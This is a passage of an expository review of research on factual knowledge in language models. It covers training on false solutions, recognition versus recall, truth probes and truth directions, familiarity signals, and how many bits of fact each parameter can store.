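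The low family shares don't show that small models prefer errors, because the measure is biased downward for these models. Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the family share should be close to 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest model gave much of its probability to solutions that weren't in its training data. This bias could hide a slight preference for the truth in the small models. The result at 86 million parameters is more reliable, since the bias can't push the share above 50%.

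The size at which a preference appears also depends on the training text. For models trained on a second set of problems, which didn't each come with both a right and a wrong solution, the family share was 50.2% at 3.5 million parameters, 57.6% at 12 million and 59.4% at 86 million. The smallest model still had a pair accuracy of 76.3%.

Another experiment shows that increasing the number of false forms can raise pair accuracy. Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on text in which the wrong solutions followed one or more false rules, with the rule for each problem picked at random. With two rules instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the family share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% and the family share fell to 38.7%. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov used the jump in pair accuracy as the main evidence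 that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. He withdraws that argument in the current version.

A model can also do well on free recall without knowing the fact. If it always writes its most probable answer, that answer can be correct because the remaining probability is split among different wrong answers. At 12 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 46.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 31.7% for those trained on a single false rule, even though the family share showed no preference for the truth.

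### When the falsehood is consistent

In the other main version of the training text, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Each problem then had only one wrong solution, so probability was not split among several wrong ones. The correct solutions' share was 43.5% at 3.5 million parameters and 48.8% at 86 million. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which gave them a small advantage. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct solutions' share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. The models learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

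A 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. This supports the imitation account of TruthfulQA, in which a model repeats the claims most common in its training text. Random errors were less harmful than a consistent false rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model had a family share of 36.1%, above the 20% it would get by copying frequencies.

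A consistent falsehood usually survives training in these experiments, but one separate experiment was an exception. Its false rule added the same number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The share of the correct solutions was above 50% at every size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Each problem still had only one wrong solution, of nearly the same length as the correct one, so neither splitting nor length explains the result. Krestnikov has no explanation for it either.

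Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. The family share was 54–57% for random errors and 49–51% for a single false rule. In a third version, a digit in the problem determined which of the random version's possible errors appeared, and the share fell to 43–45%. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the false solutions because they could predict them or were just less confident in the correct ones. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule selected.

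### From mathematics to ordinary text

These experiments have an exact baseline because Krestnikov controlled how often every answer appeared and could list every possible error. Neither is possible with ordinary text. In a version with Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names of people, places and other things with random names of the same type. Pair accuracy was about 70%, but a model that copied frequencies would have chosen correctly in almost every pair, so the figure is weak evidence about any preference for the truth.

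Family share did no better. Paragraphs with a single name to replace each had about 2,800 possible false versions. A perfect model would give the true version nearly all of the total probability, but an 86-million-parameter model trained only on the original paragraphs gave it 5.6%, because the small probabilities of the many false versions added up to far more than the true one's.

The consistent replacements are easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one false version. When Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on in half of the training text, the models favoured the true version in 46–49% of pairs. These pairs were not controlled for length, but the result provides no evidence that the models filtered out a consistent falsehood in natural language.

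For a test of capitals, splitting is probably a smaller problem than in the mathematics experiments. Most text gives the right capital, so a model that copies frequencies has in effect learned the fact. Splitting matters more for obscure facts. A small model might give the true author of a book a probability of 1% and spread the rest over thousands of other names. It would then give the true statement the higher probability in nearly every pair, despite being far from certain of the answer.

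### Shortcuts in models that know the figures

A model can also have the relevant facts and not use them. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten post-trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare things by a number, such as the lengths of two rivers or the populations of two countries. They asked about each pair in six wordings and both orders. They separately asked each model for the individual figures and worked out which answer those figures implied.

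Comparing the figures the models gave produced the right answer much more often than asking the models to compare directly. The smallest models scored barely above chance on direct comparisons, although their own figures would have given better answers. Larger models were better at direct comparison but did not always give more accurate figures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but were worse at comparing. The measured gap between the two methods may be slightly too large, because when a reply contained several numbers, the scoring program used the one closest to the truth.

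Lehmann and colleagues found that models used three shortcuts, favouring an answer because of its position in the question, because it was better known, or because its name tends to occur in similar contexts to words like "largest". Each shortcut, like the model's own figures, could point to the right or the wrong answer, so they selected questions in which every combination was equally common, to measure each effect separately. Position had the largest effect of the three shortcuts. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured.

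A simple formula using only these shortcuts predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did. The largest models relied more on their figures, especially when the figures were accurate or far apart. Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, though their answers still sometimes contradicted their figures.

Asking each question in both orders cancels any advantage from favoring one position, but a model can still score above chance by picking the better-known option. The better-known country has the larger population in 68% of the pairs, so a program that always picked it would score 68%, far above the range expected from guessing on roughly 390 pairs. The same method would score 63% on cities and 50% on the heights of buildings. It would score only 24% on the atomic numbers of chemical elements, because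 light elements such as carbon and oxygen are the best known. An above-chance score on populations is therefore weak evidence that a model used any population figures, even if it has them.

### Association as partial knowledge

These associations are arguably a kind of factual knowledge themselves. Text about Poland mentions Warsaw more often than London because Warsaw is in Poland, and a model that has picked this up has learned something true. Michaelov and colleagues point out that relying on related words usually helps predict text, and that people seem to do it too. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that relying on fame may be reasonable when a model's figures are unreliable.

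The reply is correct that association carries information, and this makes the line between knowing and not knowing less sharp. But association doesn't specify the relation. Both Sydney and Canberra are associated with Australia, and that alone doesn't determine which is the capital. A model that has only the association will be wrong whenever another city is more strongly associated with the country than its capital is. Whether a score counts as knowledge of capitals depends on whether the model gets those cases right.

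Retraining experiments suggest that indirect evidence accounts for much of what small models get right. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on two collections of text and tested them on facts from BEAR. They kept only facts whose subject and answer occurred together at least ten times in the training text, and counted a fact as learned only if the right answer ranked first in all three wordings of the fact. Then they trained new models without the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that contained only one of them, unless that name was very common.

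| Training text | Facts tested | Full text | After removal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 0.04% |

At least four-fifths of the accuracy remained, possibly because the models pieced the answers together from other sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also estimated which training sentences most influenced the Wikipedia model's correct answers. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

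Another explanation is that the filter missed some direct statements, since text can refer to a person or place in many ways. Removing sentences can also correct a model's answer by reducing mentions of a wrong one. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, a model can switch to "Prague" on the question about the Czech Republic. In the Wikipedia experiment, 261 facts were correct only before the removal, and the overall scores imply that around 160 were correct only after it. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. The small drop therefore doesn't prove that the models never read the facts they got right.

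*Rewriting History* (2025) reports a similar result from a shorter stretch of training. The experiment used facts that a model had begun to answer correctly between two saved versions. It repeated the training between those versions without the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than it would be from always giving the most common answer for the relation. Removing every mention of the subject or the answer stopped the learning. However, the model might have already seen direct statements of the same facts in the large amount of text it was trained on before the first saved version.

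### Controls that separate association from the fact

A researcher can test for the relation by keeping the subject and the two answers fixed and changing only the question. The table continues the invented Australia example.

| Opening | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra divided by Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The largest city in Australia is | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

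If the model relied only on how closely it associates each city with Australia, the ratio would be the same in both rows. It is 15 times higher when the question is about the capital, so the model has learned some connection between Canberra and being a capital, even though it still gets the forced choice wrong. Comparing the ratios also removes the effect of how common each name is, because the same two names appear in both rows. The comparison doesn't remove every association, since "Canberra" may occur near the word "capital" in many texts. Adding countries whose capital is also their largest city wouldn't help, because both questions would have the same answer.

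Well-chosen false answers can reduce the effect of some of these other sources in an ordinary test of pairs. Pairing Warsaw with Kraków, another large Polish city, removes most of the help a model gets from knowing which cities are in Poland. For numbers, researchers can balance the questions as Lehmann and colleagues did, so that fame favors the wrong answer as often as the right one. Where the possible answers form a short list, as in BEAR, they can also report the true answer's share of the total probability. Without Krestnikov's control over the training text, though, there is no reason to expect that share to be 50% for a model that copies frequencies.

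Experiments that remove training text need a control, because having less text may by itself make a model do worse. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes one in its test of whether models can recall facts in Persian that they learned from English. One version of the Persian training text lacks every sentence that mentions a fact's subject and answer together, and another lacks every sentence that mentions the subject. A control version lacks randomly chosen sentences but keeps all those that mention a subject or an answer. If accuracy falls much further with the first version than with the control, the loss comes from the missing sentences about the facts rather than the smaller amount of text.

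## What models can recognise or represent but not state

A small model can often pick the true answer from a pair even when it cannot produce that answer itself. This is partly because choosing between two answers takes much less information than naming one of many.

### The information each task needs

Picking one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits of information. A forced choice between two capitals therefore takes at most 1 bit, while naming one of 200 equally likely capitals takes about 7.6 bits.

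A model can have some of those bits without having all of them. Suppose that after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.02 and spreads the other 0.98 over 199 other capitals, which average about 0.005 each. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it names Ouagadougou one time in 50. If it always gives its most probable answer, it names Ouagadougou only if every other capital is below 0.02, and a few common names will probably be above that.

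The same model is usually right when it has to choose between Ouagadougou and a randomly drawn rival. Ouagadougou has a probability of 0.02, so at most 48 of the 199 rivals can have a higher one, because 49 would together exceed the remaining 0.98. Ignoring ties, Ouagadougou is therefore more probable than at least 151 rivals, or 76% of them. If only ten rivals have a higher probability, this rises to 95%.

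A model with no information would give each capital a probability of 0.005. This one gives the right capital four times that probability, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 of the 7.6 bits. The table shows a simpler case, in which a model narrows the 200 capitals to a shortlist that includes the right one and then guesses from that list. For example, knowing roughly which part of the world a city is in might cut the list to 50.

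| Capitals on the shortlist | Information | Names the right capital | Prefers it to a random rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 bits | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 1% | 75% |
| 50 | 2 bits | 2% | 88% |
| 10 | 4.3 bits | 10% | 98% |
| 2 | 6.6 bits | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 7.6 bits | 100% | 100% |

The first 2 bits of information about a fact raise forced-choice accuracy on pairs by 38 points and recall by only 1.5, while the last bit doubles recall and adds almost nothing to forced-choice accuracy. If larger models hold more bits about each fact, forced-choice accuracy should therefore rise at smaller model sizes than recall.

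The advantage of recognising the right answer over naming it depends on drawing the false answer at random. A model that scores the right capital above all 199 wrong ones ranks it first, so it has enough information to name it. Choosing harder false answers therefore narrows the gap between recognising and naming.

### Teaching models invented facts

It is hard to tell how often a model has seen a real fact. Davidson and colleagues avoided this by inventing 150 facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

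The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers tested generation by asking the models to name the cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure was right. They proposed both correct and incorrect cures and scored verification by balanced accuracy.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could verify facts well above chance while generating almost none of them correctly, so the different chance levels of the two tests can't explain the gap. More training usually closed the gap, though the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model still had one when training ended. Larger models learned faster. Prediction error on the training sentences fell steadily throughout, so it didn't indicate when either ability would appear.

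Models forgot in the reverse order. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and then levelled off. Verification accuracy settled at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. The bits argument could explain this, though the experiment didn't test it. If new training makes what a model has stored less precise, the model can lose the few bits that separate the right answer from the closest wrong ones and still have enough to reject most wrong answers.

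That argument doesn't explain what happened when the researchers changed an answer. They rewrote all ten sentences about a fact to give a new answer and trained the models again. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Nothing in the new text said the old answer was wrong. Because the models produced the new answer, they would probably have preferred it in a forced choice between the two, but asking about each answer separately can't show that preference.

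Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using facts that differ in how much people write about them. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If these verdicts are independent, the model, given one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, would accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither.

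Generation and verification abilities were both high from earlier years onwards for share prices, which receive more coverage than basketball. Winning lottery numbers receive little coverage, and generation never fully reached the level of verification for them. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps between the two abilities than the larger versions, although OpenAI and Google don't publish the models' sizes.

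How well the models verified answers also depended on which false answer they were given. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the US singles chart in a given week, they were worse at rejecting songs that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting other songs from the top ten. They had apparently learned roughly when a song was popular, which is enough to reject most wrong songs but not those closest in time.

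The experiments with invented facts are limited because they added facts to finished models through short, clear sentences, while models learn most facts during pre-training, from messier text. The results for commercial models suggest that the same order holds for facts learned in pre-training, but nobody controlled what text those models were trained on.

### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

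A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

One test of whether a model has encoded a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, uses the Wikipedia passage containing that fact. The model sees the passage up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and is asked to continue it. In another version, a question replaces the last sentence of the passage. The model answers each version eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are correct.

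A fact counts as known if the model, without seeing the passage, gets more than half of its answers right on each of four questions. In two of them, Calderon and colleagues ask in different words where Oasis played first, and in the other two they ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They run all four both with and without letting the model reason in writing first. A fact that is encoded but not known even with reasoning is a recall failure, and one that is neither encoded nor known is an encoding failure.

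In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures, by contrast, made up a growing share of the errors as size increased, and peaked at 33% with written reasoning and 40% without it. The strongest commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them.

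The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. It would appear to have a serious recall problem even though all the questions were equally hard for it. Real answers aren't independent, so this example overstates the effect.

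The same objection applies to the comparison of popular and obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of the facts it had encoded. Requiring four successes turns a small difference in pass rates on individual questions into a large difference in recall. If the pass rates were 95% for popular subjects and 88% for obscure ones, and each result were independent, 81% and 60% of facts would pass all four. The fall in encoding failures as model size increases is safer evidence, because it comes from applying a single definition to all four Gemma models.

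Written reasoning gives more direct evidence that models store some facts they fail to recall. When models trained to reason wrote out their reasoning, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Recalling these facts takes a single step, which leaves little to work out, so reasoning more likely helps the model reach a stored answer, for instance by first writing down related facts.

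Reversing a question can also make a fact harder to recall without making it harder to recognise. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it was reversed. When questions listed four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the connection in both directions and struggle only to retrieve it. But picking one of four options takes at most 2 bits of information, so a model can succeed with much less than the full connection. The presence of "Oasis" among the options also lets the model use what it learned in the original direction, from the band to the club. The result shows that the fact is available in some form, but not that the model has stored it in both directions.

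### How a probe works

These tests all rely on a model's outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead look there, before it answers, for signs of whether a statement is true.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The activation for the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

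To train a truth probe, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave models statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They recorded the activation h at the final full stop and subtracted the average activation μ over all the training statements. Then they looked for the list of weights w that best predicted the labels through the formula

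P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

The product w·(h − μ) is the sum of the numbers in h − μ, each multiplied by its weight in w. Training changes these weights but not the model. The researchers then test the probe on statements that were not in its training data. They call w a truth direction because moving an activation along it makes the probe rate the statement as more likely to be true.

An even simpler method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. If each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, the averages after centring might be (1.0, 0.4) for true statements and (−1.0, −0.4) for false ones, giving the direction (2.0, 0.8). A new statement at (0.5, −0.2) would score 2.0 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.70.

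A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. If most of the true statements in a collection mention China, a probe can learn to detect the word "China" rather than truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the score a classifier reaches using only simple features of the input. Only the part of the probe's score above the floor can be credited to something the model has worked out.

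### Truth directions in larger and smaller models

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known study of truth probes across model sizes. Its models, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, are now dated, but its design is still useful. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers. They trained each probe on one or two kinds of statement and tested it on other kinds, since a probe that has learned something specific to cities should fail on Spanish words.

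Probes trained on one topic worked better on other topics in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false.

The change with model size was clearer for number comparisons. In the 7-billion model, the main differences between activations reflected surface features, such as whether a statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

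Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave the models a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new statement to label. While a model processed a false statement, they added the truth direction to its activations. An effect of 0 means that the label didn't change, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements.

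One direction came from statements about cities and their negations. Adding it to false Spanish translations had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion one, and subtracting it from true translations had effects of 0.97 and 0.95. A direction found from sentences about cities can therefore change whether a model labels a Spanish translation true or false, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone.

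Much smaller models also carry a truth signal. Vicidomini trained probes on 14 models of about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of true and false statements, and separately measured what share of 200 such facts each model could complete. The table shows seven of the models.

To see whether a probe finds more than the model can recall, suppose that the activations separated the recalled facts perfectly and placed all the others in between, with no information about their truth. A randomly drawn true statement and false statement would then be in the wrong order half the time if both came from unrecalled facts, and never otherwise. With a share k of facts recalled, the AUROC would be

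1 − (1 − k)² / 2

| Model | Facts recalled | AUROC from recalled facts alone | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 31% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

In six of the seven models, the probe does better than it would if the model knew only the facts it can recall. The difference is too small to mean much in the 0.5-billion model, but it is 7 to 9 points in four of the others. Some of the difference may come from facts that a model could have recalled if the test had accepted more wordings. The exception is OLMo-2 1B, which recalls about as many facts as its neighbours in the table, but a probe can barely tell true statements from false ones using its activations. A model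 of this size therefore doesn't always have a clear truth signal.

Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the probe's score and recall both rise with size. A truth signal therefore appears in smaller models too, although the Llama 2 results might suggest that only very large models have one. The larger models seem to add a signal that works across different kinds of statement.

### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

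*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models, which are trained to predict tokens, would separate true statements from false ones in their activations. It suggests that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can better predict the next statement.

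They tested the idea in a very small transformer (the kind of network that nearly all language models use). They trained it on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Poland, Warsaw". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. After "France, Paris, Poland", a model that has learned the capitals should put nearly all its probability on "Warsaw", but after "France, Lima, Poland", it should spread its probability over every possible answer.

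When there are many possible attributes, recognising the type of sequence saves the model an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit if half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version works by comparison. Given "France, Paris", the layer adds the capital it has stored for France and subtracts the one in the input. If the two match, they cancel, so the activation is smaller than when they differ and both remain. Normalisation then rescales every activation to the same overall size. This enlarges whatever else a small activation contains, including the prediction for Poland, so the model is more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a probe can separate true from false statements after normalisation but not before.

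A one-layer model trained on 99% true sequences memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training text, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. When there were no false sequences, the signal never appeared in the fully trained version. Somewhat larger networks trained on ordinary English sentences also learned the facts before they developed the truth signal. This order fits the comparison mechanism, since a model can't check "Paris" against a stored capital until it has stored one.

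It is less certain whether real text has the required pattern. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event took place, so a correct report that a planned strike didn't happen would contain an event marked false. The clustering is therefore only indirect evidence that false claims occur together.

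Llama 3 8B behaves as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues put either two true or two false sentences before a statement about the language a person speaks. After the false sentences, the model gave the correct language about 4.6 times less probability than after the true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations in one layer usually raised that probability again. They present their small model as one way a truth signal can arise, and don't claim that large models use the same mechanism.

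### Truth and likelihood

A probe that seems to detect whether a statement is true may instead be detecting how likely the statement is, since the two usually go together. On Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement. On their Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.95.

Truth and likelihood diverge in statements containing "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Across negated statements, the correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. A probe that detected likelihood would therefore do worse than chance on these statements.

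To check whether truth probes were only detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on ordinary text to distinguish endings with the most likely token from endings with the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on sets of statements where the true ones tended to be less likely than the false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements, including negated ones, didn't have this problem in the larger models.

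The intervention results are less clear about whether the model represents truth separately from likelihood. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction taken from likely and unlikely text to false Spanish statements had an effect of 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why it worked so well. Affirmative Spanish statements that are true are also more likely as text, so this test can't fully separate the two.

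A probe also needs negated statements in its training data, or activations from the right layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore represents something closer to truth than the association between a subject and an answer.

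Poulis and colleagues traced the same reversal across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, they ranked negated statements almost entirely backwards, with false ones above true ones. They got both kinds right only in the middle layers. The model seems to represent whether the city and the country belong together first, and to incorporate "not" in later layers. A probe on an early layer can therefore score very well on affirmative statements while detecting association rather than truth.

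In the same study, even in the later layers, probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on statements that required counting cities in a list or doing arithmetic. Truth directions are most reliable when a model only has to retrieve a fact.

Negation also can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. All their statements are uncontroversial, so truth and common belief never differ in their data. A probe trained on these statements might well mark a popular myth as true.

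### Familiar names without reliable facts

A probe might also detect that a model has seen a name before. This can't explain the results for cities, because a true and a false statement about the same city contain the same name. But it matters when researchers use a probe to show whether a model knows about a person or a place.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and factual accuracy in Bielik, a family of Polish post-trained models. The test used 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names. Each prompt asked who the person was, and a probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. Separately, each model answered each question five times, and another language model judged the answers. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

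| Parameters | AUROC for famous against invented names | Fully correct on famous athletes, strict judge | Fully correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but its answers about the famous athletes nearly always contain an error. Many of these errors are invented achievements credited to a correctly identified athlete, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also failed some answers because the 64-token limit had cut them off, so the lenient scores are probably the fairer measure. Strict and lenient scores both rise steadily with model size.

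The comparison is imperfect because the 7-billion-parameter model is a cut-down version of a larger one. Famous names are also easy to tell from invented ones. Recognition might still improve with model size for moderately famous names, but a score already near 1 can't show this.

Probes did at least as well at separating famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.998 or higher, as they did with invented names, so the high scores don't come from the invented names looking odd. Trying many layers and keeping the best doesn't explain the scores either. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search, 95% of the best scores were below about 0.74.

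Probes were much worse at predicting whether a model would answer correctly about an athlete it recognised. The best reasonably balanced result was 0.929 in the 11-billion-parameter model, but it is based on only nine athletes with errors and 33 without. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the most evenly balanced comparison gave 0.584, which a probe can match with shuffled labels. Based on the 0.929 result, Brzezinka suggests that the larger model may carry some signal of its own accuracy.

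One would expect this if recognition needs fewer bits than recall. Every passage that mentions a person helps make the name familiar, but only some of those passages contain any given fact about them. A model can therefore recognise Lewandowski's name long before it has stored the facts of his career.

The models almost never used this signal in their answers. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals, both from the 11-billion-parameter model, and one was hedged.

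## How many facts fit in the parameters and where they are stored

A parameter usually takes up 16 bits of memory, so a model with 160 million parameters takes up about 2.6 billion bits. Only part of that space can hold facts. Researchers measure how much by training models on invented material whose information content they can calculate exactly.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of up to 10 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 200 possible cities, a birth city carries log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and all of a person's details come to 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use. For 1 million people, that adds log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits each, which makes about 55 bits per person, or 55 million bits for everyone.

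Allen-Zhu and Li wrote these details out as English sentences and trained models of the GPT-2 type on them, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the right details. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of p has stored

log₂(200 × p)

bits about it. That is 7.6 bits if p is 1, 6.6 bits if p is ½, and none if p is 1/200, so half-learned facts count in part.

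Dividing the total by the parameter count gives bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models reached about 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. They learned almost all the facts in sets that required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that ratio, about 30 million parameters are enough to store the facts about the million people above.

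Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reached a higher figure with a different definition. They trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and there are no patterns to learn. They counted a sequence as memorised to the extent that the model would help to compress it. An ideal compression program needs −log₂ P bits to write down a sequence to which the model gives probability P, so the amount memorised is

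704 + log₂ P(sequence)

A model that treats all sequences as equally likely scores zero. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total score rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the memory for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%.

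The gap between 2 and 3.5 bits may exist because biographies require a model to learn English sentence patterns and recognise the same fact in different wordings, while random sequences always appear in the same form. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter for models memorising random labels. The number of bits per parameter depends on the material and the training, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size.

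A recent experiment seems at first to break this rule. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a given number of random facts perfectly. For 49,920 facts, the model needed only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. Each answer is one of 16,640 names and carries 14 bits, so the facts total about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of those parameters. No parameter can hold that much, since computers store each one in 16 or 32 bits.

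Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table. Each name in this experiment was a single token with its own row in the table, and the table made up 99% of the model. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all sets of 1,560 facts or more, which matches the result for biographies.

### Counting facts instead of bits

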